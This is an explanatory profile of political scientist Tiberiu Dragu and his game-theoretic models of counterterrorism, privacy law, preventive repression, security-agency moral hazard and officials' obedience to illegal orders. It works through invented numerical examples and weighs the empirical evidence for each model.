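# Tiberiu Dragu: career and models of security, repression and digital technology

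## Education, appointments and method

Tiberiu Dragu is a political scientist at New York University (NYU). He builds mathematical models of conflicts between governments and the people who oppose or threaten them, and uses them to study when governments repress, how they prevent terrorism, whether their police and soldiers will obey, and what the law can do about any of this. Readers interested in artificial intelligence and state power are most likely to come across his name through a 2021 article on digital authoritarianism, which he wrote with the political scientist Yonatan Lupu. Dragu is not an AI specialist, and none of the eighteen articles he lists from 2011 to 2025 has artificial intelligence in its title. His models are still relevant to these readers because they deal with how governments and the people they monitor respond to each other. A new surveillance technology can be included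 in such a model as a change in how easy or hard it is for someone to act.

### Posts and collaborators

NYU lists Dragu's degrees as a B.A. from Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania (2002), an M.A. from Pittsburgh (2005) and a Ph.D. from Stanford (2009), where he studied in the political science department. His surname is pronounced "DRAH-goo", according to the University of Illinois press release *Not all citizens' votes created equal*.

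By February 2011 Dragu was Assistant Professor of Political Science at the University of Illinois at Urbana–Champaign, according to the affiliation in his *Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011). He was still there on 1 September 2011, the date of the university's *A Problem with Democracy* (2011). He had moved to NYU as Assistant Professor by October 2013, when the *Journal of Politics* published Dragu and Polborn's *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (2013). He held the same rank in May 2015, according to the author note in *The Rule of Law in the Fight against Terrorism* (2015), a plain-language summary on the *American Journal of Political Science* website. In July 2026, NYU's *Faculty Information* listed him as Associate Professor in the Politics Department.

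Fifteen of his eighteen articles have co-authors. Mattias Polborn, who held a chair in economics and political science at Illinois, co-wrote two, one on why officials might refuse illegal orders and one on legal limits in counterterrorism. Xiaochen Fan, an economist who finished a Stanford doctorate in 2011 and now teaches at NYU, co-wrote three, on checks and balances, electoral competition, and how bureaucrats can constrain repression under emergency powers.

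Dragu's other regular co-authors are political scientists. He and Lupu wrote a 2018 article on repression in a regime's last days, before their article on digital authoritarianism. He and Adam Przeworski wrote a 2019 article on preventive repression, which includes surveillance, censorship and similar measures meant to keep opponents from organizing. He has also worked with Livio Di Lonardo on counterterrorism policy (2021 and 2025), with Michael Laver on coalition government (2017 and 2019), and with Jonathan Rodden of Stanford on how federations distribute money.

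### Federations, coalitions and courts

Seven of the eighteen articles concern neither terrorism nor repression. The study with Rodden, which pairs a model with data, had the widest reach outside the discipline.

Many federations give small provinces more seats per head than large ones. Wyoming and California, for example, each have two US senators, though California has 66 times as many people. In *Representation and regional redistribution in federations* (2010), Dragu and Rodden modelled bargaining in a legislature that sets both taxes and grants. The model implies that over-represented provinces should get more money regardless of their income. This differs from the view that grants follow need, which would favour poor provinces whatever their number of seats. Dragu and Rodden tested the prediction on thirty years of data from nine federations: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Germany,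 Mexico, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. Other things equal, the most over-represented provinces could expect more than twice the federal funding per head of the most under-represented ones, and in some South American examples the ratio was five to one.

Dragu told the University of Illinois that the relationship "cannot be explained away", which is a little strong for observational data. He and Rodden controlled for population density, poverty, economic development, location and past political power. But Senate seats are not assigned at random, and some other trait that small provinces share could still account for part of the gap. In their favour, the pattern holds in all nine countries, which makes a purely local explanation for any one of them less convincing. They left open whether a federation stays stable when the citizens of under-represented regions must permanently pay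 large subsidies.

Dragu's articles with Laver deal with coalitions under *incomplete information*, where players do not know each other's aims exactly. He wrote with Oliver Board on judicial review, and with Hannah Simpson on veto players, the actors who must consent to a change of policy. Dragu describes both this work and his work on security as being about how to structure and constrain government power, in democracies and elsewhere. Courts, second chambers, coalition partners and privacy laws are all ways to stop a government from doing what it would otherwise do.

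### A small game

Dragu describes his specialism as positive political theory. It is called "positive" because it seeks to explain what political actors do rather than what they ought to do. Its main tool is game theory, which analyses how individuals behave when one person's best choice depends on what somebody else chooses. One course in the field, the University of Rochester's *PSCI 408 Positive Political Theory II*, takes its examples from Congress, voting, international relations, political economy and law.

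In a made-up case with two players, a government chooses an amount of surveillance, *s*, between 0 and 1, and its opponents choose how much to organize, *m*. Surveillance stops a share *s* of the organizing, leaving *m*(1 − *s*). The opponents gain this amount and the government loses it. Each extra unit of effort also costs more than the last. The total cost is *m*²/2 for the opponents and *c* × *s*²/2 for the government, where *c* measures how costly surveillance is. A player's **payoff** is its gains minus its costs.

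Each side has a **best response** to the other's effort. Organizing slightly more adds to the opponents' payoff at rate 1 − *s* and reduces it at rate *m*, so they choose *m* = 1 − *s*. Slightly more surveillance prevents damage at rate *m* but reduces the government's payoff at rate *c* × *s*, so the government chooses *s* = *m*/*c*. The opponents' effort is a **strategic substitute** because it falls when the government's effort rises, while the government's effort is a **strategic complement** because it rises with the opponents' effort.

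An **equilibrium** is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. If *c* = 1, the two conditions both hold only when *s* and *m* are both 0.5.

If surveillance becomes a fifth cheaper, *c* falls to 0.8. The opponents anticipate this and organize less, which leaves the government with less to watch. In the new equilibrium, surveillance is 0.56 and organizing is 0.44. If the opponents had kept organizing at 0.5, surveillance would have risen to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Most of the results in Dragu's papers are **comparative statics**, which means they show how an equilibrium shifts when one condition changes.

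So far the example has assumed that surveillance deters people, but it might instead anger them, so that organizing is worth more to them the more the government watches. The opponents' gain is then *m*(0.25 + *s*/2), and everything else, including the government's payoff, stays the same. Their best response becomes *m* = 0.25 + *s*/2, so their effort is now a complement as well. With *c* = 1 the equilibrium is still 0.5 and 0.5, but it is very different after the fall in cost.

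| Case | Surveillance | Organizing | Government's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either version, cost 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Deterrence, cost 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.321 |
| Backlash, cost 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.389 |
| Either version, cost 0.8, law caps surveillance at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.350 |

The last column is the sum of the damage that surveillance fails to prevent and the government's spending on surveillance. In the backlash version, the cheaper technology leaves the government worse off, because each side's effort increases the other's and the government ends up paying for much more surveillance of a much larger opposition. A law that held surveillance at its old level would spare the government part of that loss, lowering the total from 0.389 to 0.350. A mere promise to hold back would not be credible. The opponents know that if they stayed at 0.5, the government's best response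 would be about 0.63, and they organize accordingly. In the deterrence version, the same law leaves the government worse off, since its total would be 0.321 without it.

Governments delegate surveillance to agencies. In economics, the government is the *principal* and the agency is its *agent*. **Moral hazard** is the problem that an agent can serve its own interest because the principal does not fully observe or control what it does. If *c* = 1 but the agency feels only four fifths of the cost of surveillance, perhaps because others deal with the complaints about lost privacy, it behaves as though *c* were 0.8, while the government still bears the whole cost. The government's loss then rises from 0.375 to 0.458 in the backlash version. In the deterrence version it falls to 0.352, because the overzealous agency deters opponents in a way the government could not have done itself. Moral hazard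 is often bad for the principal, but one has to solve the game to know whether it is.

### What a model can establish

Unlike the agent in that example, who does too much, the agents Dragu and Polborn studied may do too little. In their model, a ruler picks a policy that may break a legal limit and relies on a large number of administrators (police, soldiers, security officers) to carry it out. Each administrator decides how much effort to put in. Someone who carries out an illegal policy faces an expected penalty of *T* × *K*. *K* is the penalty, which grows with that person's own effort. *T* is the chance of receiving it, which requires that the ruler loses power and that someone then holds the administrator to account.

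*T* depends on what all the administrators do together. If they repress vigorously, the ruler probably survives and none of them is penalised. An administrator who expects vigorous colleagues therefore has a reason to be vigorous, and one who expects colleagues to make little effort has a reason to do likewise. Because the administrators' efforts are complements, the game can have several equilibria, some with high effort and some with low, under identical laws and penalties.

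Dragu and Polborn prove that a higher chance of punishment, or a penalty that rises faster with effort, makes the ruler respect a wider range of legal limits. The proof takes the type of equilibrium as given, and they acknowledge that this makes the result hard to test by comparing countries. Two countries might differ only in how harshly they punish officials for past abuses. If officials in the harsher country settle on high effort and officials in the milder one on low effort, the milder country may well be more law-abiding. A researcher who found that pattern might conclude that punishment does not work, even though in the model more punishment would help in each country taken alone.

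Theorists also test a result by changing an assumption and solving the game again. In the basic model, administrators receive the rewards of their work whether or not the ruler survives. When Dragu and Polborn make the rewards depend on the ruler's survival, every result still holds. The results get stronger when penalties grow with the distance between the policy and the legal limit, and the main conclusions hold when administrators disagree about how secure the regime is. These checks are good evidence that the conclusion does not depend on one convenient equation, but they are no evidence that officers in any actual regime weigh their chances of prosecution this way when given an order. Establishing that would require evidence about the officers themselves.

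A proof settles whether a conclusion follows from its premises. This is useful because political arguments often draw conclusions that their premises do not support. In their 2014 article on counterterrorism, Dragu and Polborn constructed a consistent case in which the executive wants security and voters punish an executive that fails to provide it, yet an executive with a free hand does not deliver more security. One such case is enough to show that the two premises do not guarantee more security from an unconstrained executive, but the proof cannot establish how often the world resembles that case.

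They concluded in the summary for AJPS that "at the minimum" the burden of empirical proof should lie with the officials who want discretionary powers. That seems fair, because officials who say that wider powers bring more security are making a factual claim that the logic of elections alone cannot establish. But people who want legal limits *on security grounds* should also provide some evidence. In the small game above, the same cap on surveillance helps the government if its opponents respond with anger and hurts it if they respond with fear, and the two kinds of opponent behaved exactly alike before the technology changed.

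## Models of security and liberty in democracies

Dragu has published five articles since 2011 on how democracies try to prevent terrorism, using models to look for cases in which citizens lose liberty without becoming safer. In the months after a major attack, governments tend to widen the powers of their security services and weaken protections for privacy, speech or due process. The articles start from the common argument that citizens become safer in return for the liberty they lose.

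### Privacy and the security agency

*Is There a Trade-off between Security and Liberty?* (2011) models a game between an antiterrorist agency and a terrorist organization. In the model, reducing legal privacy protections does not necessarily improve security. Dragu considers a second result more important: the agency always wants less privacy protection, even when the reduction makes an attack more likely. This preference, the "executive bias" of the article's full title, matters because the agency's expertise gives it unusual influence over the law.

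In the model, weaker privacy protection lowers the agency's cost of detecting terrorist activity and raises the terrorists' cost of preparing an attack. Dragu describes the basic game in *The Moral Hazard of Terrorism Prevention* (2017) as related to the 2011 one. The agency chooses its effort, *e*, and the terrorists choose their level of activity, *t*, at the same time. As in the deterrence version of the small game in the previous section, more terrorist activity makes the agency work harder, and more effort by the agency deters the terrorists.

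In one version in the 2017 article, the chance of an attack is *t*(1 − *e*), so *e* is the share of terrorist activity that the agency stops. Suppose that each side values the outcome at 1, that effort costs the agency *a* × *e*²/2 and that activity costs the terrorists *b* × *t*²/2. In equilibrium

*e* = 1/(1 + *ab*), *t* = *a*/(1 + *ab*), and the chance of an attack is *a*²*b*/(1 + *ab*)².

Weaker privacy lowers *a* and raises *b*. The table shows what can follow, with made-up costs.

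| Privacy law | Terrorist activity | Agency effort | Chance of attack | Agency's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 8.0% | 0.240 |
| Weak, mainly hinders terrorists (*a* = 0.45, *b* = 1) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 9.6% | 0.203 |
| Weak, mainly helps surveillance (*a* = 0.25, *b* = 0.6) | 0.22 | 0.87 | 2.8% | 0.123 |

In the middle row, the terrorists do less, but the agency cuts its own effort so much in response that an attack becomes more likely. The agency is still better off, because the burden of its effort falls from 0.160 to 0.107, which more than offsets the extra risk. The bias arises because the agency finds vigilance burdensome and welcomes anything that lets it be less vigilant, even if it is neither hungry for power nor badly informed. In the bottom row, the ordinary trade-off holds and weaker privacy makes people safer.

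Lower surveillance costs for the agency always reduce the chance of an attack in this game. Higher costs for terrorists increase it if *ab* is below 1, that is, if the agency already stops more than half of terrorist activity. Dragu proves the general version of this condition for restrictions on free speech, which he treats as affecting only the terrorists' costs. He concludes that such restrictions are more likely to backfire where counterterrorism budgets are large, where terrorism is a prominent issue, and where the minority that terrorists claim to represent is alienated from the rest of society. Weaker privacy also lowers the agency's costs, so for small changes it reduces security only if the terrorists' costs rise by more than twice the percentage by which the agency's costs fall.

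The perverse result also occurs only if the agency reduces its effort. If it kept its effort at 0.80 in the middle row, the terrorists would cut their activity to 0.20 and the chance of an attack would halve, from 8% to 4%. The trade-off therefore returns if something other than the level of threat, such as a rigid budget or a director's fear of blame, fixes the agency's effort. The agency would gain from a binding promise to stay at 0.80, since its loss would be only 0.184. The terrorists know, however, that if they cut their activity to 0.20, the agency's best response would be an effort of about 0.44.

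The agency's preference is also not obviously a bias. Leaving aside any value they put on privacy itself, taxpayers would share that preference if they valued the saved effort as much as the agency does. Dragu argues in the 2017 article that effort is a greater burden for the agency than for the population it serves. He points to well-documented bureaucratic failings, such as rewarding the quantity of intelligence over its quality. This is plausible, but it is an additional claim about real agencies.

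In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that there is a frontier between security and liberty. A government below the frontier can have more of both, while a government on it can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. In *Security and Liberty* (2014), Vermeule maintained that none of the many critiques undermines this trade-off thesis. Dragu's result does not undermine it either, because a cut in privacy that makes people less safe has moved policy below the frontier, and restoring the privacy would improve both security and liberty. The disagreement is about how close governments are to the frontier. Executive bias is a reason to doubt that they stay close to it when they take the agency's advice, because the agency would keep asking for less privacy after security had started to fall.

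Dragu cites no direct test of whether agencies relax when privacy weakens. The empirical studies he cites in 2017 concern whether repressive tactics reduce terrorism, and several found that such tactics can be counterproductive. He also points out that any test is difficult because agencies have an interest in exaggerating how many plots they foil. His historical cases include that of Louis Andrieux, a nineteenth-century Paris police prefect who secretly financed the first anarchist periodical published in France. He also cites recent plots in which FBI informants encouraged the suspects. These cases fit his account of agencies that magnify a threat to justify their powers, but they are weak evidence for it because police also infiltrate groups simply to catch people.

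### Elections and the help of communities

In 2014, Dragu and Polborn examined an obvious reply to the 2011 article, that security agencies answer to elected politicians and voters can remove politicians who fail to keep them safe. Their model has a representative citizen, an elected executive, and the ethnic or religious communities that potential terrorists come from. Members of these communities can help prevent attacks by discouraging extremism or reporting what they know.

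The executive chooses an amount of repression, *s*, and the community chooses an amount of help, *i*. Both reduce the chance of an attack. The key assumption is that repression makes the community care less about preventing attacks, which makes it less willing to help. The citizen sees only whether an attack has happened and is less likely to re-elect the executive if one has.

When voters care more about terrorism, the executive has more to lose from an attack and chooses more repression, which makes the community help less. Dragu and Polborn's condition for this to make an attack more likely is, in essence, that the lost help would have prevented more attacks than the added repression does. This happens, for example, if an extra unit of repression directly prevents two attacks in a hundred but loses help that would have prevented three. The condition is easier to meet when repression directly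 prevents few attacks, when the community's help is valuable, and when repression easily reduces its goodwill.

The executive in this model knows all of this and still does not hold back, because counterterrorism is largely secret. The community cannot see how much repression the executive has chosen, so it responds to the amount it *expects*. One more secret operation does not change that expectation, so it does not reduce cooperation. The community understands that this tempts the executive to repress more, so it expects a high level of repression and withholds its help accordingly.

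A legal limit that everybody knows about can solve this problem. Suppose the law caps repression slightly below the level the executive would have chosen. The executive loses almost nothing directly, because the last bit of repression brought it almost no net benefit, and the community now expects less repression and helps more. Dragu and Polborn prove that some range of limits leaves the executive better off by its own standards. They also prove that some range of limits increases the net benefit of prevention, not counting the value of re-election.

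AJPS published their summary under the subtitle "Less Executive Power, More Security", which goes further than this proof. The proof allows an attack to be either more or less likely under the limit than before. The executive may gain more from repressing less than it loses in security. A separate result is that greater pressure from voters never makes an attack more likely if the limit is always set at the level that is best for the executive under current conditions. The benefit therefore comes from a public limit that the executive cannot exceed, and does not require judges or legislators to know more about terrorism than the executive does.

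The argument depends on repression alienating people. If it did not, more pressure from voters would always reduce the chance of an attack, and a limit on repression would only hinder prevention. Here Dragu and Polborn have better evidence than Dragu had for the 2011 mechanism. They cite research among Muslim minorities in the United States and Britain which found that the perceived legitimacy of counterterrorism was the main factor in people's willingness to help. They also cite a study of more than 800 elections in 115 countries from 1968 to 2002, which found that attacks with at least one casualty raised the probability of a change of government by 20.3%, against 1.3% for attacks without deaths or injuries. These studies support two steps in the argument. The result about security also depends on the lost help outweighing what repression prevents, which they do not measure.

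Dragu and Polborn also doubt that a government could earn a community's trust over time by showing restraint, without any law, because politicians worry about the next election and secrecy can hide a broken promise for years. They report that their results hold under several changes to the model, including one in which the community imperfectly observes the executive's policy. This version matters because real counterterrorism operations do leak.

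### Restrictions that follow an attack

In January 2015, mass rallies defended free expression after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Less than a week later, the French government began a crackdown on speech that supported terrorism, and prosecutors launched 150 cases within three weeks. Dragu treats this response as typical of democracies since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asks what happens if everybody expects it before an attack.

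His 2017 model has two periods. If no attack happens in the first, the law stays the same. If one does, the government restricts free speech, which makes terrorist activity harder in the second period. The terrorists then do less, and the agency's job becomes easier. An attack is still very bad for the agency, but this later benefit gives it slightly less reason to prevent one. This is close to the original meaning of *moral hazard* in insurance, where people take less care of what they have insured.

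The restrictions could help or hurt the terrorists, because they make terrorist activity harder but also lead the agency to reduce its effort. Dragu proves that if the terrorists expect to lose overall, both sides have less at stake in the first period and the agency's effort falls. If they expect to gain, terrorist activity rises. At least one of these harmful changes must therefore occur, although the chance of an attack does not necessarily rise.

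In Dragu's worked example, restrictions imposed after an attack triple the terrorists' costs. Without this policy, the chance of an attack is 25% in each period. With it, the agency's effort in the first period falls from 0.50 to 0.45, terrorist activity rises from 0.50 to 0.53, and the chance of an attack rises to 29%. If an attack occurs, the restrictions lower the risk in the second period from 25% to 19%, but the expected number of attacks across both periods still rises from 0.50 to about 0.52.

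The effect may be smaller in practice than in the example, where the agency's gain from the later restrictions equals 16% of its stake in preventing an attack. If its stake is ten times as large and all else is equal, the gain is only about 0.2% of it. An agency whose leaders would lose their jobs and reputations after a major attack is probably closer to the second case. The logic still holds there, but it gives little reason to expect a noticeable drop in effort.

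The result means that an evaluation of a new law has to count any attacks that the expectation of restrictions helped cause. A study that compared terrorism before and after the law would miss those attacks, and could find a fall and attribute it to the restrictions.

### Uncertain threats and attentive voters

The two articles with Livio Di Lonardo also model elected governments but leave out the community. The shorter one, *Counterterrorism Policy in an Uncertain World* (2021), concerns governments that do not know how dangerous a terrorist group is. Di Lonardo and Dragu found that a successful attack is more likely when the government expects the group to have a low capacity for violence than when it expects a high one. A plausible explanation, consistent with the earlier models, is that a government prepares less for an enemy it thinks is weak. They argue that this finding should affect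 how people judge governments and security agencies. A successful attack by a group that looked weak may, for instance, be weaker evidence about an agency's competence than it seems.

Di Lonardo and Dragu (2025), in *When salience undermines representation*, showed that the more an issue matters in an election, the further policy on it can move from what voters want. The politician in their model weighs security against civil liberties exactly as voters do, but also wants to be re-elected. Nobody knows for certain how competent the politician is. Voters see whether an attack happens but not the policy, so they treat an attack as a sign of incompetence. The politician therefore chooses harsher measures than voters would, and the gap widens as terrorism matters more to how people vote.

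Unlike the 2011 and 2014 models, this one assumes a trade-off between security and liberty, in which harsher policy always reduces the chance of an attack but also reduces liberty. Voters would accept a higher risk of attack in exchange for more liberty. Evidence that surveillance or detention prevents attacks would count against Dragu's earlier claims about security, but not against this argument.

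The 2025 argument depends on voters being unable to observe the policy. A voter who knew how harsh the measures were would give the politician less credit for a year without attacks, since even an incompetent government can prevent some attacks if its measures are harsh enough. Disclosure might therefore serve some of the purpose that Dragu and Polborn assigned to legal limits, at least where a government can reveal the scale of its measures without helping terrorists avoid them.

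## Models of repression and the officials who carry it out

Authoritarian rulers usually have more to fear from opponents who organize than from voters. Governments use two kinds of repression against such opponents. *Preventive repression*, such as surveillance and censorship, is meant to stop them from organizing. *Reactive repression* is force used against people who have already mobilized, as when soldiers fire on a crowd.

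Measuring repression requires this distinction, because successful prevention leaves little violence to count. Suppose opponents in each of two countries plan ten protests. In the first, the police arrest the organizers of nine and break up the tenth by force. In the second, all ten go ahead and the police break up three by force. A list of violent crackdowns would show one in the first country and three in the second, so the first would look freer.

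### Politics and corruption in the security services

Dragu and Przeworski's *Preventive Repression* (online 2018, print 2019) assumes that authoritarian rulers stay in power mainly through prevention. Rulers leave this work to specialized security agencies, which creates a moral hazard problem.

Dragu and Przeworski distinguish two ways agents serve themselves. In what they call *politics*, agents use their influence to take some of the ruler's *rents*, the income and privileges that come with power. For instance, a security chief might demand a lucrative ministry for an ally. In *corruption*, agents enrich themselves without reducing the ruler's rents, perhaps by extorting money from shopkeepers.

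Dragu and Przeworski prove that, in their model, the ruler and the agent are both better off when politics is the agent's only option than when the agent can choose between politics and corruption. The ruler is also more likely to stay in power. These results are surprising because one might expect a ruler to mind politics more than corruption, and an agent to welcome having both options.

A made-up example, much cruder than a full model, shows one way this can happen. A ruler's rents are worth 100 if the regime survives and nothing if it falls. The ruler offers the security chief a bonus, *w*, paid out of those rents only if the regime survives. The regime has a 90% chance of survival if the chief works on prevention, and a 50% chance if the chief neglects it for a private scheme.

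Suppose first that politics is the only scheme available, and that it would bring the chief another 32 of the ruler's rents if the regime survives. With a bonus of *w*, the chief expects 0.9*w* from working and 0.5(*w* + 32) from politics, so a bonus of 40 is just enough to make working as good as politics. The ruler therefore offers 40 and expects 0.9 × 60 = 54. Offering nothing would leave the ruler with an expected 0.5 × 68 = 34, because the chief would neglect prevention and take 32 of the rents.

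Now suppose that the chief could also take 20 in bribes from the public, whether or not the regime survives. Corruption is worth 0.5*w* + 20 to the chief, which is always more than politics. The ruler would now have to offer 50 to make the chief work, for an expected payoff of 0.9 × 50 = 45. The ruler does better by offering nothing and tolerating the bribes, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 100 = 50.

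| Schemes open to the chief | Bonus | What the chief does | Regime's chance of survival | Ruler expects | Chief expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics only | 40 | Works on prevention | 90% | 54 | 36 |
| Politics and corruption | 0 | Takes bribes | 50% | 50 | 20 |

The ruler tolerates the bribes because the public pays them. This also leaves the chief worse off, because the ruler no longer finds it worthwhile to pay for diligence. The chief would promise to stay honest in return for a bonus of 40, but the ruler would not believe the promise, because even with that bonus the chief would expect 40 from corruption and only 36 from working.

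The result does not hold for every set of numbers in this example. If bribes brought in only 17, the ruler would prefer to offer 42.5 and keep the chief working. The chief would then be slightly better off than with politics alone, and the regime would be just as safe. The result depends on how much bribes bring in, and presumably also on the details of Dragu and Przeworski's assumptions. Their proof is a good reason not to see corruption as a cheap way for a dictator to reward the secret police, but it does not show that corruption weakens every dictatorship.

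They conclude that opportunities for corruption undermine authoritarian rule. If they are right, foreign advisers who help a dictatorship reduce corruption in its security services may spare citizens some bribes but also make the secret police more diligent and help the regime last.

### What an illegal order costs the ruler

When prevention fails and a crowd gathers, a ruler needs many officials to obey at once. Some may refuse or obey half-heartedly.

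Dragu and Polborn argue that law can limit a government because a ruler depends on administrators, who have their own reasons to worry about the law. They are answering Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, who thought the idea incoherent because the government would have to bind itself. No ruler can promise administrators protection forever. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers for human rights abuses within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. In Chile and Argentina, courts began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after military rule ended.

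As the first section explained, administrators in this model put less effort into illegal orders than into legal ones, and how much less depends on what they expect of each other. Policies lie along a line, the law permits everything up to some point, and the ruler's favourite policy lies beyond it. The ruler can stop at the legal limit and get full effort, or go further and get less. The ruler respects the limit if it is close enough to the favourite policy, and otherwise breaks the law and accepts the reduced effort.

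In Dragu and Polborn's example, administrators put an effort of 2 into carrying out a legal order. An illegal order has two stable equilibria. In one, effort is 1.876 and each administrator has about a 3% chance of later punishment. In the other, effort is 0.592 and the chance is about 84%.

The ruler in this example values a unit of effort as much as a unit of policy. If administrators are eager, the ruler respects the law only when the legal limit is within 0.124 of the ruler's favourite policy, which equals the effort an illegal order would lose. If they are reluctant, the ruler respects a limit up to 1.408 away. Dragu and Polborn attribute the first 0.124 to sanctions and the remaining 1.284, about nine tenths of the total, to coordination among the administrators.

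Dragu and Polborn chose the numbers to show that coordination *can* matter more than sanctions, so that share is not an estimate for any real country. Coordination alone would not restrain the ruler, because without any risk of punishment, administrators would put full effort into illegal orders and the ruler would have no reason to respect the law.

The limit that holds in practice can also differ from the legal one. In a variant of the example, the ruler's favourite policy is 3 and the law allows policies only up to 1.8, but administrators work hard for any policy up to 2 and put in less effort beyond that. The ruler's payoff is 0.8 from obeying the law, 0.876 from a policy of 2 and 0.592 from a policy of 3, so the ruler chooses 2 and breaks the law slightly.

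Dragu and Polborn suggest that human rights laws could help administrators settle on low effort, provided that everybody knows the laws and knows that others know them. This would be a reason to publicize such laws even where courts rarely enforce them. Their model does not prove this, because it does not determine which equilibrium administrators reach. A ruler can also try to influence administrators' expectations, for example with military parades and public oaths of loyalty.

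### Expectations at the endgame

In *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame* (2018), Dragu and Lupu used a simple game to show that repression can become a coordination problem once dissent is powerful enough, which is also when the potential for abuse is greatest.

A few invented payoffs show why the strength of the opposition matters. An officer who obeys an order to shoot gains 1 if the regime survives and loses 3 if it falls. An officer who refuses loses 2 if the regime survives and nothing if it falls. Obeying is then better only if the regime is more likely than not to survive.

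The regime will survive a small protest even if most officers stay in their barracks, so each officer obeys regardless of what the others do. When only a united force could defeat the crowd, each officer has to guess what the rest will do. If they all expect obedience, they all obey and the regime survives, but if they all expect refusal, they all refuse and it falls. Both outcomes are equilibria for the same officers, payoffs and crowd.

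A leader who expects officers to doubt one another is less likely to order repression. Dragu and Lupu call this restraint the *logic of expectations*. They distinguish it from the *logic of consequences*, in which people hold back because they fear sanctions, and the *logic of appropriateness*, in which they hold back because they think repression is wrong. The logics of expectations and consequences overlap in the invented game, where expectations matter only because an officer who obeys has something to lose if the regime falls. Sanctions and expectations may therefore be hard to tell apart in practice.

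According to Dragu and Lupu, expectations have the greatest potential to restrain repression in *anocracies*, regimes between democracy and dictatorship. This is plausible because officers in a firmly established dictatorship rarely have reason to doubt that it will survive, while courts and professional norms in a democracy may rule out an order to shoot before anyone has to guess what colleagues will do.

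Dragu and Polborn illustrate the coordination mechanism mainly with the Arab uprisings of 2011. Soldiers in Tunisia and Egypt did not use force against the demonstrators, and the rulers lost power. In Bahrain and Syria, soldiers were willing to use force, and the rulers stayed in power longer. These outcomes fit the theory, but they do not show what the soldiers expected of each other. Soldiers in Bahrain and Syria may simply have had more to lose from a change of regime.

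Officials may also refuse because of what they know about the protesters. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes some protests as "ungovernable", meaning that officials cannot control them with their available tactics. Some officials know better than their superiors which protests these are, which gives them an opportunity to defy orders. Such an official could refuse without guessing what colleagues will do. Either explanation could account for officers declining to confront a huge crowd, so examples of refusal are not enough to decide between them.

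### How rulers keep officials obedient

Dragu and Polborn expect rulers who understand these incentives to try to change them by hiding illegal policies where they can, since officials have less to fear from crimes that are never discovered. They also expect rulers to appoint people who would suffer anyway if the regime fell, such as relatives or members of the ruler's ethnic group. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi kept the regular army weak, maintained a well-trained private force and gave family members key political and economic positions.

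Officers who have taken bribes for years may expect to suffer if the regime falls, which gives them a stronger reason to obey the ruler's order to shoot. Corruption might then weaken a regime while its opponents are still organizing and strengthen it once they are in the streets. If so, its total effect on the ruler's survival depends on which stage is more dangerous.

Governments can also use vague emergency powers to get officials to carry out repression. Nineteenth-century constitutions in Latin America let executives "take the necessary measures" against internal threats, and governments often used these clauses to put down peaceful dissent. Such a clause can make an illegal order look legal, and administrators in the 2013 model give full effort to legal orders. Dragu and Fan returned to emergency powers in *Self-Enforcing Legal Limits* (2020).

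The 2013 model tends to support a new government punishing the old regime's subordinate officials, even if the leaders who gave the orders go free. Dragu and Polborn acknowledge that this may seem unfair, but they argue that officials who expect an amnesty will be more willing to carry out illegal orders, and leaders will then be more willing to give them. Junior officials may also be easier to prosecute, because they committed the abuses directly and often lack the political influence to resist.

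But harsh punishment can backfire, because officials who already face the maximum penalty have nothing more to lose from further crimes and may do anything to save the regime. Dragu and Polborn therefore suggest that it might be better to concentrate on crimes from the regime's last years and leave early ones unpunished. They admit that it is hard to know how far back prosecutions should go. If the period is too short, officials may expect the regime to survive long enough for their crimes to go unpunished. If it is too long, they may again feel that their punishment cannot get any worse.

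Repression may also fail when officials carry it out faithfully. In *On repression and its effectiveness*, Dragu (2017) asked whether democratic governments choose counterproductive measures because they want to stop an attack before the next election. He found that short-sighted electoral motives are not enough to explain this choice. Outsiders' limited ability to observe counterterrorism is an important factor in his model. Secrecy plays a similar part in his 2014 model with Polborn.

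### Why the evidence is hard to read

Researchers often test whether dissent causes repression by checking whether force follows protest, but this can mislead because governments and potential protesters both act on what they expect. A government that foresees unrest in a province may arrest the organizers beforehand, and people who foresee arrest may stay at home. Researchers therefore observe only the protests that went ahead anyway, which may be unusual in ways that also affect how the government responds.

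Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, used rainfall to test whether dissent causes repression, following research on voting in the United States. Rain discourages people from protesting, but in principle it gives the government no separate reason to use more or less force. If repression falls when rain keeps protesters at home, dissent was probably causing some of it. Economists call a variable used this way an *instrument*.

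They combined rainfall data from African provinces and US states with data on dissent and repression. Where governments practised preventive repression, dissent had no significant effect on responsive repression. They had predicted this, arguing that a government that has already acted to prevent dissent has no obvious best response to the dissent that remains. They also argued that governments that do not act beforehand should be more likely to repress afterwards.

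This is better evidence than a simple comparison of protests and crackdowns, and it supports Dragu and Przeworski's decision to study prevention separately. It is not conclusive, because the lack of a significant effect does not prove that the effect is zero, especially if the data on repression are poor. Rain may also influence repression in other ways, such as keeping the police indoors or changing harvests and therefore local grievances.

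A more direct approach would be to count the protests that governments blocked. Security alerts sometimes warn of a planned protest, so researchers can check whether it took place. But if it didn't, the organizers may have called it off for their own reasons, and secret plans would not appear in the alerts.

None of this tests what happens inside a security agency. Researchers often measure a regime's capacity to repress by its security budget or number of personnel, but Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) use another model in *Strength in Numbers* to show that these figures can mislead. When corruption and similar problems in the security services get worse, spending can rise while repressive capacity falls. The earlier example illustrates part of the problem, since the temptation of 17 in bribes raised the ruler's offer to the security chief from 40 to 42.5 without making the regime any safer.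 A researcher who measured strength by spending could therefore mistake a badly run secret police for a formidable one. Internal records that come to light after a regime falls would be more useful, particularly if they covered pay, bribery and the plots that agents discovered or missed.

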